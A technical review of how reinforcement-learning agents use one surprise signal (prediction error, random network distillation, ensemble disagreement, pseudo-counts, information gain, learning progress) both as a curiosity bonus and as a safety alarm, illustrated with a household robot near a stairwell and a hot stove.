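# Using the Same Surprise Signal as a Curiosity Reward and as a Danger Warning

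## Why one signal is used both to attract an agent and to warn it

A surprise signal is a number that increases when a learning machine encounters something unexpected or unfamiliar. Researchers use such signals in two opposite ways. In exploration research, they reward the machine for surprise because it indicates what the machine has yet to learn. In safety research, they treat the same surprise as a reason for the machine to slow down, stop or call for help, because it is more likely to make mistakes in unfamiliar surroundings. Someone building a robot that must learn its way around a house without damaging it will want both uses, but will often have only one such signal available.

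Most research on both curiosity rewards and danger warnings uses reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and error. In the standard setup, described in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022), a learner (the agent) observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and a reward function gives that choice a positive or negative score. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the total reward over time, usually counting later rewards a little less than earlier ones. Harm affects training only if a designer represents it as a number, either as negative reward or as a separate cost with a limit on its total.

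Rewards can be very rare. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained an agent in a nine-room maze from the video game Doom, where it received +1 for finding a vest and zero for everything else. The best route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps, so an agent moving at random would hardly ever reach the vest, and would learn nothing from failing. The usual remedy is an exploration bonus, or intrinsic reward, which the agent gives itself for reaching surprising or unfamiliar situations.

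### Surprise as something to seek

The simplest surprise signal is prediction error, the difference between what a model predicted and what the agent then observed. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an agent with a world model, a network that predicts the next input from the last input and action. The agent receives reward whenever the prediction is wrong. Schmidhuber expected this reward to fade as the model learned. The agent goes where its model predicts badly, the model trains on what happens there, and the error and the reward fall until the agent becomes "bored" and moves on. He also identified the main flaw, which researchers now call the noisy-TV problem. Where the world is random, the error never falls, so the agent stays.

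This early work mostly left out harm. Schmidhuber's (2005) retrospective, *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, assumes that building a world model is good and explicitly sets aside the worry that "curiosity may kill the cat." It treats pain, such as from bumping into a wall, as negative external reward, which the agent in the simplest version adds to its curiosity reward. Handling pain separately from curiosity is reasonable, but it means the robot learns about walls by colliding with them.

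Pathak and colleagues made the idea work on images. Their agent does not predict pixels. One network learns to guess, from two successive views, which action the agent took in between. To do that it has to encode whatever the action affected, and it can ignore, say, leaves moving in the wind. A second network predicts the encoding of the next view, and its error is the bonus:

$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\|^2$$

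Here $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the encoding of the next state, the hat marks the prediction, and $\eta$ scales the bonus. The agent maximises the sum of this bonus and any external reward. With the bonus alone, it crossed a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments and found that in many games, pursuing surprise aligned well with the score the designers had written.

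An agent rewarded only for novelty can do well in games that punish mistakes, probably in part because of how games handle death. A "game over" sends the player back to the beginning, which an experienced agent has seen many times, so the agent finds less novelty after dying. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, reason this way about a human player, and they let the agent's expected bonus continue past "game over". Agents trained on the bonus alone found more rooms in Montezuma's Revenge under this rule. By contrast, a robot that falls down a stairwell in a house does not return undamaged to its starting point.

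### Surprise as a warning

Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro note in *Detecting Novel Features of an Environment Using Habituation* (2000) that spotting a change in its surroundings helps an animal both avoid predators and find food. They built a novelty filter for a robot with 16 sonar sensors. The filter sorts sonar readings into clusters and weakens a cluster's output each time it recurs, imitating habituation, the fading of an animal's response to a repeated stimulus. The novelty summed over ten metres of corridor fell from 9.17 on the first pass to 0.30 on the sixth. When the researchers then opened a door, it rose to 1.44, and after two more learning passes it fell to 0.01.

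They intended this robot to do inspections by learning a clean stretch of building, then flagging whatever differed from it. In the same year, Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro, in *Novelty Detection for Robot Neotaxis*, put the same kind of filter on a small wheeled robot with four light sensors, which turned towards whichever light was most novel. Whether a robot flagged novelty or approached it depended only on what they connected the filter's output to.

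Later work on robots uses novelty more plainly as a warning. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input and tends to rebuild unfamiliar input badly. When the camera view is novel, their robot stops relying on its neural network and reverts to a safe prior behaviour. It drove 50% faster than the safe baseline in familiar types of environment. In novel ones it drove cautiously while collecting training data, so the warning also led to learning. In the simulations in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018), a controller identifies novel pedestrian behaviour and avoids it more cautiously than a controller without uncertainty estimates.

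Input unlike a model's training data is called out-of-distribution, and out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to notice such input before acting on it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of open research problems, gives the example of a cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap. According to the survey, a good system should detect when it is performing badly and then act conservatively or ask a human.

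According to the same survey, common exploration methods that pick actions at random, or that treat untried actions as promising, "make no attempt to avoid these dangerous situations." Such methods can do only limited damage in an Atari game, but they can crash a robot helicopter. Some research on safe exploration therefore treats uncertainty as a reason for caution instead of a reason to explore. In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) compute each training update at deliberately perturbed policy parameters, which makes learning pessimistic where the policy is uncertain and gives rare unsafe actions more weight.

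### Two kinds of not knowing

A prediction can fail because the model has seen too little relevant data. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more experience can remove it. A prediction can also fail because the world is random, which is aleatoric uncertainty. For example, an agent that has watched a thousand throws of a die still cannot predict the next one. In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues add two more causes, a model too limited for its task and training that failed to find the best version of the model. Prediction error is useful as a curiosity reward only when it comes from a lack of data, but in practice all four causes contribute to it.

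This mixture is a problem for exploration because a bonus that combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty may never fade, and can keep an agent busy in places it already understands (*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove that an agent maximising a standard surprise reward will play with a random display and skip the inspection that would reveal the one fact worth knowing, which is whether an alarm will ever ring. Designers have looked for measures that isolate epistemic uncertainty better, such as how badly a trained network copies a fixed random one (random network distillation) or how far several separately trained models differ (ensemble disagreement).

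The cause of a prediction error matters less for a warning than for a curiosity reward. If a model predicts badly in some spot, a plan that rests on its predictions there is unreliable, and it hardly matters whether the cause is thin data, chance or a crude model. The two uses therefore call for somewhat different measures of surprise, even before considering harm.

### One robot in four places

Suppose a household robot computes its prediction error as each place comes into view. Its curiosity bonus equals that error, and an alarm goes off when the error reaches 1.0. The robot knows the corridor well and also knows the kitchen stove, which is hot. Today it finds a harmless room it has never entered and a stairwell it has never seen.

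| Place | Prediction error | Bonus | Alarm at 1.0 | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known corridor | 0.1 | 0.1 | silent | no |
| New room | 2.0 | 2.0 | sounds | no |
| New stairwell | 2.0 | 2.0 | sounds | yes |
| Known hot stove | 0.1 | 0.1 | silent | yes |

The bonus attracts the robot to the stairwell exactly as strongly as to the room. The alarm correctly sounds at the stairwell, but it also sounds in the harmless room and fails to sound at the dangerous stove. Changing the threshold does not help. Any value between 0.1 and 2.0 gives the same result, a higher one silences the alarm everywhere, and a lower one sets it off in the corridor too. A more sophisticated formula would not help either if prediction error were its only input, because it would still give the room the same output as the stairwell, and the corridor the same output as the stove.

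Surprise measures unfamiliarity, not harm, but the two overlap. Burda and colleagues plotted their bonus through one episode of Montezuma's Revenge and matched many of the spikes to events. Four spikes coincided with losing a life and eight with narrowly escaping an enemy, while others came when the agent passed an obstacle or picked up an object. A novelty alarm is useful because rare dangers are surprising.

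The overlap between surprise and danger shrinks with experience, so the stove is the more difficult of the two dangers. It causes no surprise because the robot's model has learned it, and a better model would weaken the signal further. In Marsland and colleagues' experiment, a cardboard box kept the robot out of an open doorway. Their filter stopped reacting to the door after two learning passes, and it would have done the same if there had been a lift shaft behind it.

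One might hope to rescue the signal by giving it a sign. Plain prediction error is a distance between observations, and a distance has no good or bad side. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, works instead with the reward prediction error,

$$\delta_t = R(s_t) + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t),$$

where $R$ is the reward received, $\hat V$ is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. It is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. That separates pleasant surprises from nasty ones, but only once they have happened, and it is no use at the stove. A robot that expects a burn to cost 5 points and then loses 5 points has an error of zero. To treat the stove properly the robot needs the predicted loss itself. The stairwell likewise calls for an estimate of something other than novelty. *GONet*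 (2018) describes a system that judges from camera images whether an indoor robot can safely cross the ground ahead, and demonstrates it as an automatic emergency stop that can keep a robot from falling down a flight of stairs.

### Why a bonus and a penalty cancel

Schillaci, Ciria and Lara (2020), in *Tracking Emotions*, call accurate prediction and the search for novelty "competing pressures within an agent." A designer who feels both pressures may be tempted to write both into the reward. Let $r$ be the ordinary reward, $e$ the prediction error, $b$ the weight of a bonus for surprise and $p$ the weight of a penalty for it. The agent then trains on

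$$r + b\,e - p\,e = r + (b - p)\,e.$$

Only the difference between the bonus weight $b$ and the penalty weight $p$ affects the reward. With $b = 0.5$ and $p = 0.3$, the robot gains 0.4 for both the new room and the stairwell, the same as with a bonus weight of 0.2 and no penalty. If the weights are swapped, it loses 0.4 in both places, so it avoids the room it was supposed to learn. If the weights are equal, surprise has no effect on the reward.

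If the bonus $f(e)$ and the penalty $g(e)$ are curved functions of the surprise $e$, their difference can be positive for mild surprise and negative for strong surprise. But the difference still depends only on $e$, so the stairwell and the room, at 2.0 each, still get the same score.

Another exception arises when the bonus and the penalty have different discounts. The random-network agent of Burda and colleagues estimates future bonus and future game reward separately, so that each can have its own discount. A designer could do the same with a bonus and a penalty on surprise. A surprise $t$ steps ahead would then have the net weight $b\gamma_b^t - p\gamma_p^t$, where $\gamma_b$ and $\gamma_p$ are the two discounts. With $b = 1$, $\gamma_b = 0.99$, $p = 2$ and $\gamma_p = 0.9$, the weight is negative for surprises up to seven steps ahead and positive for those further away. A robot with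 these settings would have reason to head for a distant stairwell but stop when it got close. It would have the same reason to stop at the door of the harmless room.

*CDE* (2025), a method for training language models, limits the curiosity bonus to $|r|/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a fixed ratio. If $\kappa$ is 2, an answer that scored −1 can gain at most 0.5, so its total stays negative however surprising it was. This cap keeps the bonus from cancelling a penalty already in $r$, but it doesn't help at a stairwell where the robot has never fallen, because $r$ contains no penalty there.

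### Ways to keep both uses

The cancellation needs one number, fixed weights, one sum to maximise and one decision-maker. Designers can give up any of these:

- They can split the signal into parts, rewarding what more data could teach and penalising what looks harmful.
- They can let its direction depend on the situation, so that surprise pays in a simulator and costs at the top of the stairs.
- They can put it in the objective and also in a constraint, so that the agent seeks surprise only while a separate total stays under a fixed limit.
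- They can leave the agent its bonus and give the warning to a separate monitor or a person with the power to step in.

*Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (2026) is an example of splitting. Its objective adds a term for information gained about how the world behaves and subtracts a term for the risk of breaking a safety constraint, each with its own weight. The paper treats the information term as a long-term contribution to safety, arguing that what the agent learns now prevents violations it would later commit out of ignorance.

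Real designs tend to combine several of these. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, call prediction error "curiosity" but deliberately keep it out of the reward. Their driving agent computes a second number, "fear":

$$F_t = \beta\,\hat c_t + (1-\beta)\,\hat\sigma_t$$

Here $\hat c_t$ is the predicted probability of a safety violation, $\hat\sigma_t$ is the model's uncertainty, and $\beta$ weighs one against the other. An expert, human or automatic, takes over when fear exceeds a threshold, and curiosity $C_t$ moves the threshold:

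$$\tau_t = \tau_{\max} - \rho(C_t)\,(\tau_{\max} - \tau_{\min})$$

The function $\rho$ rescales curiosity relative to its recent values, so a large prediction error lowers the threshold towards its minimum and makes the expert more likely to take over. The agent then learns from the expert's actions. During training, Hu and colleagues also keep average fear below a limit, which is another use of the constraint approach.

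Under these rules, the new room and the stairwell both get a strict threshold. If the household robot's model is equally uncertain about both, only the predicted probability of harm can distinguish them, and the robot has to make that prediction for a stairwell it has never seen. The stove is familiar, so it gets the most lenient threshold. The expert will step in there only if the predicted harm is large enough, and has enough weight in $\beta$, to exceed that threshold without any contribution from surprise.

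## Choosing how to measure surprise and on what data

So far the household robot's surprise signal has been the error of a single prediction. Surprise can also be measured in other ways, which differ in what raises them, how much computation they need, and whether the agent has the number before it acts or only afterwards. But the main difference between a bonus and an alarm is the data that the model behind the signal learns from.

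### Forward-model error

The prediction error described so far comes from a forward model $f$, which predicts the next state from the current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. In its plainest form, without an encoding or a scaling factor, it is

$$e_t = \|f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1}\|^2$$

Besides scarce data and randomness, complexity can keep prediction error high. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. The keys do not move at random, but predicting where each one ends up is so hard that a robot rewarded for prediction error could play with them indefinitely.

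Forward-model error takes little compute because it needs only one model, which the agent may already use for planning. The formula contains $s_{t+1}$, so the agent can compute the error only after acting. This delay doesn't matter for a curiosity bonus, but a robot that has already moved into a stairwell gets the warning too late. The error is a better alarm for trouble that builds up slowly, such as a wheel beginning to slip.

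The choice of encoding also matters. Pathak and colleagues wanted their curiosity encoding to cover whatever the agent controls or can be affected by, such as another vehicle, and nothing else. But they trained the encoder only to recover the agent's own action, and information about an oncoming vehicle may not help with that. If the encoding omits the vehicle, a curiosity bonus is still nearly as useful, but an alarm may fail to warn of a collision.

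### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) replaces the question "what happens next?" with an arbitrary question that always has the same answer. Burda and colleagues set it up in three steps:

1. They give a target network $g$ random weights and freeze it. It turns any observation $x$ into a list of numbers. The numbers mean nothing, but the same observation always produces the same list.
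2. They train a second network, the predictor $\hat g$, to output the same numbers as the target on the observations the agent collects.
3. They use the remaining squared error as the surprise signal:

$$e(x) = \|\hat g(x) - g(x)\|^2$$

Training reduces the error on familiar observations and on others like them. The error tends to stay high elsewhere, where the predictor has not been trained. Two of the four causes of prediction error listed earlier do not apply, because the target contains no randomness and a suitably designed predictor can copy it.

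Burda and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on mixtures of zeros and one other digit, varying the proportions but keeping the total number of images fixed. The zeros stood for states the agent had seen many times, and the other digit for states it had rarely visited. The predictors' error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose. Ordinary gradient training did not generalise so far that the predictors copied the target on every possible input. This answers the objection that a perfect training procedure could find such a predictor, and then nothing would ever seem new.

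At run time, the method needs only a forward pass through small networks. Burda and colleagues replaced the RND error with forward-model error in an otherwise identical agent. The average final score in Montezuma's Revenge was 8,152 with RND and 400 with forward-model error. The gap was much smaller in Gravitar (3,906 against 3,371), and in Pitfall! neither agent scored any points.

The RND error can serve as a bonus or an alarm because the robot can compute it from the view at the top of the stairs, before taking a step. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, a 2025 paper on exploration bonuses, objects that this error is a distance without a natural unit, and that nobody can predict how fast it will shrink with repeated visits. A designer therefore has to measure the error on real data to set an alarm threshold.

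### Ensemble disagreement

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta train several forward models $f_1, \dots, f_k$ and measure how far apart their predictions are:

$$d(s_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \|f_i(s_t,a_t) - \bar f(s_t,a_t)\|^2$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average prediction. They used five models, each with its own starting weights and random resample of the data. Disagreement is high in unfamiliar places because the models have learned nothing there that would make them agree. It falls with experience, even where outcomes are random, because every model learns to predict the same average outcome.

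The formula does not contain $s_{t+1}$, so the robot at the top of the stairs can compare "go forward" with "turn back" before doing either. This makes disagreement attractive as an alarm as well as a bonus, but it takes more computing. In the experiments in *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ensemble has 26.47 million parameters, compared with 2.65 million for a single forward model.

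RND may be able to replace an ensemble while using less compute. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that, for infinitely wide networks, half the average squared error of an RND model with $K$ outputs has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble of $K+1$ networks. In a small experiment with ten training points, the gap between the two measures shrank as the networks got wider. It is still unclear how far the result holds for networks of ordinary width, which learn their own features.

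The proof also shows a limitation of both measures. In this idealised setting, the variance at a new point depends on the training inputs and the network design, but not on the outcomes in the training data. A robot that has been somewhere similar would therefore get the same signal whatever happened to it there.

Ensemble members can also agree when they should not. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that separately trained networks for graph-structured data ended up with different weights but nearly the same predictions. They agreed even on shifted data, where their errors grew. Larger models can make this worse. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), disagreement between random forests, which are themselves ensembles of decision trees, fell as each forest gained trees. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) found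 that measured epistemic uncertainty collapsed as networks grew, and that it did not fall steadily with more data. Such a collapse ends exploration early when the signal is a curiosity bonus, and makes the model look confident when the signal is an alarm.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that poor training is not the only cause of the problem. Suppose a hidden switch decides whether a stair gate is locked, and has no effect anywhere else. A robot that trains only in the corridor will never learn the switch's position, but one look at the gate would reveal it. So whether experience can remove epistemic uncertainty depends on where the experience comes from. Young proves that when networks are trained across many data sets to predict from whatever data they receive, their disagreement can shrink to zero while this uncertainty remains. For networks that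 fit a single data set exactly, the disagreement comes from their random starting weights, and a training setting determines its size. In one of Young's experiments, the ensemble's uncertainty estimate fell by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty did not change.

### Visit counts and pseudo-counts

In a small world, an agent can count how often it has tried each action in each state. A standard bonus is $\beta / \sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N$ is the count and $\beta$ is a weight. The square root is used because the uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Counting fails in large worlds because almost every state is new. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a simulated walker whose states and actions together have 26 dimensions. With only ten bins per dimension, the table of counts would need $10^{26}$ entries.

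Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, get around this with a density model, which assigns a probability to each observation. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an observation before the model trains on it, and $\rho'$ the probability after it has trained on it once. If the model behaved like a table of counts, these would equal $\hat N/\hat n$ and $(\hat N+1)/(\hat n+1)$, where $\hat n$ is the total count. Solving for $\hat N$ gives the pseudo-count:

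$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

For example, if seeing an image once more raises the model's probability for it from 0.0100 to 0.0198, the pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99, because the model had little left to learn. The bonus in the Atari experiments was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, which is 0.5 for something new and about 0.005 after a hundred visits. With this bonus, the agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

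The agent needs one density model, which it has to update and query at each observation. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) lists two of the conditions the model must meet: observing something must never lower the probability the model assigns to it, and the model's learning rate must decay over time.

Visit counts make good bonuses but poor alarms because they record only exposure. A robot's hundredth visit to a stove lowers the signal whether or not the robot gets burned. A density model can still provide an alarm if it learns only from safe examples and treats improbable observations as suspicious. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared nine alarm scores on robot manipulation tasks, and the best came from a density model of successful runs.

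### Expected information gain

The measure closest to the purpose of exploration is how much an observation would change the agent's beliefs. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown parameters of the agent's world model and $h_t$ for its history so far. The expected information gain of an action is

$$I(s_{t+1};\theta \mid h_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta\mid h_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\,\|\,p(\theta\mid h_t)\big)\right]$$

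where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new beliefs have moved from the old. The gain is high when the possible outcomes would support different versions of the world model. It falls as the agent's beliefs settle, and a coin the agent already knows to be fair offers none.

Computing the new beliefs exactly is generally impossible for a neural network, so Houthooft and colleagues approximate them by giving every weight a mean and a spread. After each transition, they calculate how one update step would change these values and use the resulting divergence as the bonus. This requires an extra update calculation for every transition.

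Bellemare and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the density model, the information an observation gives about the model is at most $1/\hat N$. After 100 visits, this bound is 0.01, while $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ is 0.1. Citing a theorem by Kolter and Ng, they conclude that an agent whose bonus shrinks as fast as $1/\hat N$ explores too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

The agent also needs parameters that it can estimate from its data. *Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that moves strangely on ice and may be unable to tell whether the ice or a worn motor is the cause. Their method looks for combinations of physical parameters that the data can determine and reduces the influence of the rest. These two steps improved performance on navigation and manipulation tasks by 35% and 22%.

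Information gain is therefore mainly useful as a bonus. It makes a poor alarm because a low value doesn't mean that a place is safe. The value can be low because the robot understands the place or because going there would teach it nothing.

### Comparing the measures

A fair comparison of surprise measures changes only the measure. *InDRiVE* (2025), which trains driving agents without external reward, gives disagreement, forward-model error and RND the same features, stored experience and training budget. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), which models the behaviour of fruit flies, compares RND, disagreement, an information-gain measure and learning progress (how much the prediction error has recently fallen). Its layer sizes imply about 1.1 million trained parameters for the five-model ensemble and about 0.28 million for RND, so model size differs as well as the measure.

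Such studies compare the measures as bonuses, while Xu and colleagues compare scores as alarms. A measure that ranks well in one role may not rank well in the other, because a bonus only has to put places in a useful order, while an alarm needs a number with a stable meaning. *Sample-Efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (Iten, Treven and colleagues, 2025) states a condition that would serve both roles: a model is well calibrated if, with high probability, its error stays below a known multiple of its stated uncertainty $\sigma$ everywhere and at all times. The paper uses $\sigma$ as a bonus, but under this condition $\sigma$ also limits how wrong a plan's predictions can be. Gaussian processes, a classical statistical model, meet the condition under suitable assumptions, while neural networks may need recalibration. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*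 (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) warns that good uncertainty estimates are hard to get in complex environments.

### A predictor that keeps learning and one that stops

A curiosity bonus has to fade, or the agent would never move on. The predictor behind the bonus therefore learns from everything the agent visits, including dangerous places. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their RND agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They suggest that such states may stay surprising because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience. With enough practice, the surprise would fade there too, and an alarm based on the same predictor would stop going off.

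The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. The robot keeps returning to the top of the stairwell, where its surprise starts at 2.0. The alarm again goes off at 1.0. One predictor trains on every visit, and its error on visit $n$ is $2/\sqrt n$. The other trained only on known safe places and then stopped learning.

| Visit | Error, still learning | Alarm | Error, frozen | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
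| 1 | 2.0 | sounds | 2.0 | sounds |
| 10 | 0.63 | silent | 2.0 | sounds |
| 100 | 0.20 | silent | 2.0 | sounds |

The first alarm is silent from the fifth visit on, although the stairs are as steep as before. The frozen predictor keeps triggering its alarm but would work badly as a bonus. Over 100 visits it would give the robot 200 points, against about 37 from the other predictor, and it would still be giving 2.0 per visit at the end.

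A designer can get both a curiosity reward and a danger warning by running two predictors. With RND, they can share one random target, so the second role adds only one more small network. At the hundredth visit, the first predictor's error is 0.20 because the robot knows the place well, while the second's is still 2.0 because nobody has included the place among the safe examples.

The frozen predictor also reflects someone's judgement about which data were good, which surprise alone does not. If the designer leaves the hot stove out of the safe examples, the alarm can sound there even when the robot knows the stove well, provided the stove looks different enough from safe surfaces. The harmless new room will also set off the alarm until someone adds it to the examples. Some failure detectors for robots, including the one in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025),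 train RND only on successful runs.

An alarm's encoder and scaling constants need to be frozen along with its predictor. Burda and colleagues rescale observations by a running average and spread, and divide the curiosity bonus by a running estimate of its variability. This helps a bonus, but in an alarm the running estimates adapt to a hazard as the robot keeps encountering it, so the same threshold comes to correspond to a different level of surprise.

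### When normal changes

Radio monitoring offers a close parallel. In *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?*, Ardic and Koyuncu (2026) simulated receivers that learn the normal background power and raise an alarm when a rogue transmitter appears. A receiver that kept learning gradually absorbed the rogue signal into its background estimate, so its score fell below the alarm threshold while the rogue was still transmitting. At the learning rate in their main experiments, a lone receiver would absorb about 64% of a constant rogue signal within 67 samples.

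The main defence is a gate that stops learning while the data look suspicious. This kept the alarm on, but the learned background stopped updating and became outdated as conditions drifted. When each receiver relied on its own gate, 37% to 44% of the contaminated samples still got into training. A rogue transmitter could use short bursts to evade a gate that checked only a smoothed average. Checking each sample as well made the gate much harder to evade.

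Sharing models adds another risk. Without defences, a receiver that never picked up the rogue still got a distorted background model from its neighbours, and the distortion grew in proportion to how often the rogue was on. Household robots that pool what they learn could have the same problem. If one robot often visits the stairwell, the alarm could weaken in another that has never been there.

A frozen alarm fails in the opposite way when what is normal changes permanently. If the owner refurnishes the house, the alarm will keep going off. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends a separate detector for such changes. When it triggers, the system suspends its alarm decisions, retrains on data from the new normal, and then resumes. A household robot would then have no working alarm while its surroundings are least familiar, so it would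 need to stay out of unchecked rooms until someone has confirmed which of the new data are safe.

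## Keeping an explorer from being drawn to randomness

If the household robot's owner leaves a television on static, the robot's prediction error and curiosity bonus both stay high however long it watches. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* compares an agent caught by this noisy-TV problem to a gambler at a slot machine.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, model the next observation as a part determined by the state and the action, plus noise determined by neither. They distinguish state noise, where the television is already on and the agent has to stand in front of it, from action-triggered noise, where the agent holds the remote control and can produce a random picture at will.

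Noise is harder to filter out when the agent's own actions trigger it. The curiosity encoding of Pathak and colleagues drops only what the agent's actions do not affect. If a picture changes when the agent presses a button, the change reveals which action the agent took, so training favors keeping it in the encoding. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) lists this as one weakness of learned encodings and describes designing a noise-proof encoding as an open problem.

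A better model does not solve the problem either. Burda and colleagues note in their large-scale study that even with a perfect model, the expected reward for surprise equals the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how widely probability is spread across the possible outcomes. The agent therefore seeks out the most random transitions it can find. Making the agent more patient does not help. Viteri and colleagues show that it still prefers a random display even as the discount factor approaches one, when later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

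### The experiments of 2018

Burda and colleagues had not seen this effect in their games, so they tested for it in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with the agent starting in the room farthest from the goal. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it received a reward of +1 at the goal. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

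The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. They tried two encodings of the view, one from a frozen random network and one from a network trained to recover the agent's actions. The television drastically slowed learning with both encodings, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

In their paper on random network distillation (RND), Burda and colleagues found the same behaviour in Montezuma's Revenge, without a television. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random. An agent rewarded for forward-model error ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because at the boundary it could not predict whether its next step would take it across.

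RND avoids that trap because it does not have to predict what happens next, but it can still fail when the random pictures are new. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested RND in a grid where half the cells were random. When RND received the television's pixels, each visit produced a new pattern, and the agent got stuck just as it did with raw prediction error. When RND received only the agent's position, the pixels no longer trapped the agent. But RND still rewarded unfamiliar positions whether or not there was anything to learn there, and the agent spent only 52.8% of late training in the predictable half.

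### Rewarding the fall in error

Schmidhuber's own remedy, also from 1991, was to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for getting them wrong. This improvement is called learning progress, and in its simplest form it is the previous error minus the current one. The table below uses invented errors for six visits to a television and six to a new room.

| Visit | Television: error | Television: progress | New room: error | New room: progress |
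|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | – | 2.0 | – |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 12.0 | 0 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

The robot earns almost twice as much at the television as in the room if the bonus is the raw error. Using learning progress as the bonus instead gives it nothing at the television and 1.5 in the room, where the error falls from 2.0 to 0.5. Staying longer adds nothing once the error has stopped falling.

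Real errors fluctuate, which makes progress hard to measure. Suppose the errors at the television alternate between 1.6 and 2.4, so that the differences, +0.8 and −0.8, cancel. If the designer sets negative bonuses to zero, the robot instead receives an average of 0.4 per visit, more than the average of 0.3 in the new room. *Curiosity-Critic* reports a related failure in which measuring progress from single samples gave spurious rewards in random cells, and the agent could do worse than one that wandered at random.

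The usual way to keep an explorer from being drawn to randomness is to average its prediction errors. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) traces this approach to Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, a 2007 method by Oudeyer and colleagues. That method divides the space of sensor readings and actions into regions and estimates how fast the error is falling in each. Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), by Hou and colleagues, replaces the regions with a second neural network.

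LPM's first network, the dynamics model, predicts the next observation $o_{t+1}$ from the current observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$. Its error $\varepsilon_t^{(\tau)}$ is the logarithm of its mean squared error after update number $\tau$. The second network, the error model $g$, learns from a short queue of recent errors what the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is the expected old error minus the actual new one:

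$$r^i_t = g^{(\tau)}(o_t,a_t) - \varepsilon_t^{(\tau)}$$

At the television, the error model learns to predict the usual error, and the new error is about the same, so the bonus averages roughly zero. In the new room, the updated dynamics model predicts better than the previous version, so the bonus is positive. Because of the logarithm, the bonus depends on the proportional drop in error. If the errors in the table are mean squared errors, a drop from 2.0 to 1.0 gives the same bonus as a drop from 1.0 to 0.5, and the full drop from 2.0 to 0.5 gives $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

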